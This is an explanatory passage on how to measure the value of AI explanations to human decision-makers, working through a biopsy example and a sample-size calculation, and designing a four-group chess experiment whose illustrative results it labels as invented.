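Here, z is what the explanation contains, a is the action, s is the true state of the world, and u is the payoff. "Max" means choosing the action with the highest expected payoff, and the sum covers every possible explanation.

Guo and colleagues use the example of a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not doing one scores a fixed amount in between, here 0.5. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have the disease and the doctor knows nothing else about them.

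1. Without an explanation, doing a biopsy on everyone scores 40, and doing none scores 100 × 0.5 = 50. The best possible score is 50.
2. Suppose the explanation mentions a swollen lymph node for 32 of the 40 sick patients and 12 of the 60 healthy ones.
3. The best policy is now to do a biopsy on those 44 patients, which scores 32, and leave the other 56 alone, which scores 28. The total is 60.
4. The explanation could therefore be worth 10 points per 100 patients.

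Real doctors may not follow the best policy. Suppose that without the explanation they do 20 biopsies, effectively at random, and find 8 sick patients, for a score of 8 + 80 × 0.5 = 48. With the explanation, they biopsy three quarters of the patients with a swollen node and a quarter of the others. Those 47 biopsies find 26 sick patients, for a score of 26 + 53 × 0.5 = 52.5.

| | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain |
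|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| What the doctors do | 48 | 52.5 | 4.5 |

The explanation helps, but the doctors are still 7.5 points below what it allows. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), such a gap is likely to arise because people misinterpret the information or give it too much or too little weight. Training or a clearer display might help. If the best possible gain had been only one point, improving the display would have been a waste of time, and the designers would have needed different content.

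The doctors in this example had only the explanation to work from. Guo and colleagues prove that if an ideal user already has the case data and the system's prediction, an explanation calculated from them doesn't help. The ideal user would have seen the lymph node on the scan and known exactly what it meant. An explanation is useful to real doctors only because they overlook things and don't know everything.

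To estimate how useful an explanation could be, researchers can record what people decide without it, then calculate how much better someone could do by using the case data fully. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes a similar method for measuring the value of every signal and every decision, human or AI. Guo and colleagues applied their method to the beer and book reviews from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The explanations contained almost nothing useful that people's own judgements didn't already reflect, so researchers could have predicted from a pilot study that the explanations wouldn't help.

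They also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. Given the margins of error, the true gains could be 7 to 13 points and 3 to 10 points respectively, so the real highlights may have helped no more than the random ones. If the experiment had compared the real highlights only with no highlights, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the choice of words.

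Guo and colleagues disagree with Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation has to let people verify the recommendation. A notice giving the system's overall accuracy doesn't let a doctor verify any particular answer, but if the accuracy is low, it may lead them to rely more on what they can see for themselves, which may improve the decision.

### A complete experiment

The following design for a chess experiment tests whether an explanation prepares people for what happens after the recommendation. Chess suits the purpose because an engine can score any move. The participants are club players who know the common tactics but often miss them. They first solve 12 positions without help, which gives a baseline score for each player, and the researchers then assign them at random to four groups:

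- **No advice:** The player gets a second look at the position.
- **Advice alone:** "Knight to c7."
- **Placebic explanation:** "Knight to c7. This is the strongest move here, because the other moves available to White are all weaker than this one."
- **Real explanation:** "Knight to c7. It attacks the king and the rook, so you can take the rook next. It works only if nothing guards c7."

The players practise on 24 positions, which cover four tactical ideas. For each position, they choose a move, see the help given to their group, and choose again. Every group chooses twice, so a second look can't explain any difference between the groups. The players then take three tests of 12 positions.

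**An unexpected event.** The players see a new position with their group's help, and the researchers make the recommended move for them. The opponent then makes a good reply that the help didn't mention, and the players continue without help. If players made the first move themselves, only those who followed the advice would reach this point, and they might differ between groups. The drawback is that the no-advice group also sees the recommended move, so in this test it differs from the advice-alone group mainly in how it practised.

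In six of the positions, the program's advice assumes that a piece on the board is missing, such as a bishop that guards c7, so the recommended move fails. In the other six, the advice is sound. The researchers warn all the players that the program sometimes works from the wrong position. Players who reject all advice will avoid the six bad moves, but they will have to find the good ones themselves.

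**A new case without help.** The players return a week later and solve twelve new positions without the program. In six, one of the ideas they practised works. The other six look similar, but the idea fails, as the fork did when the rook stood on b8. Kieras and Bovair waited about as long before their final test. The delay rules out gains that last only a few minutes, which the Othello study could not do.

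A move counts as correct if an engine rates it within half a pawn of the best one, and positions that players don't finish count as wrong. The researchers adjust each group's results for its baseline score and make four comparisons:

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Advice alone with no advice | The effect of seeing the answer |
| Placebic explanation with advice alone | The effect of having something extra to read |
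| Real explanation with placebic | The effect of what the explanation contains |
| Real explanation with no advice | Whether people end up better off than if they had practised alone |

The third comparison is the main one, so it determines how many players the experiment needs. A reasonable aim is to detect a difference of eight percentage points, the gain from contrastive explanations in the exercise experiment. If players' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, each group needs about 2 × (2.39 + 0.84)² × (20 ÷ 8)², or 131 players. The 2.39 keeps the chance of any false alarm across the three tests to 5%, and the 0.84 gives each test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If a fifth of the players don't return after a week, the researchers must recruit 164 for each group, or 656 in all.

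These invented results show why the experiment needs all four groups:

| | Unexpected event | Failed assumption | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 40% | 46% | 54% |
| Advice alone | 41% | 44% | 47% |
| Placebic explanation | 41% | 43% | 46% |
| Real explanation | 53% | 57% | 54% |

Players who read the real explanation do better in every test than those who read the placebic one. A week later, though, they do no better than players who practised alone, so the explanation has only made up for the harm of being given the answers. Without the group that practised alone, the researchers would have reported an eight-point gain in learning.

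The researchers should ask for ratings and predictions at the very end, because asking earlier could change how people read the explanations. They could then show a few more positions in which the program has a piece missing, and ask both what it will recommend and what White should play. The correct answers differ, so the responses distinguish people who understand the program from people who understand the position.

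The real explanation contains a reason, a next step and a condition. If it works, the experiment can't show which of these mattered. A second experiment would have to leave them out one at a time. People would also have to check every explanation for errors beforehand, so a good result would not apply to a language model that often gets the reason wrong. A medical version would be harder to run because often nobody knows which treatment would have been best. It would probably need simulated patients, with their response to each treatment set in advance.
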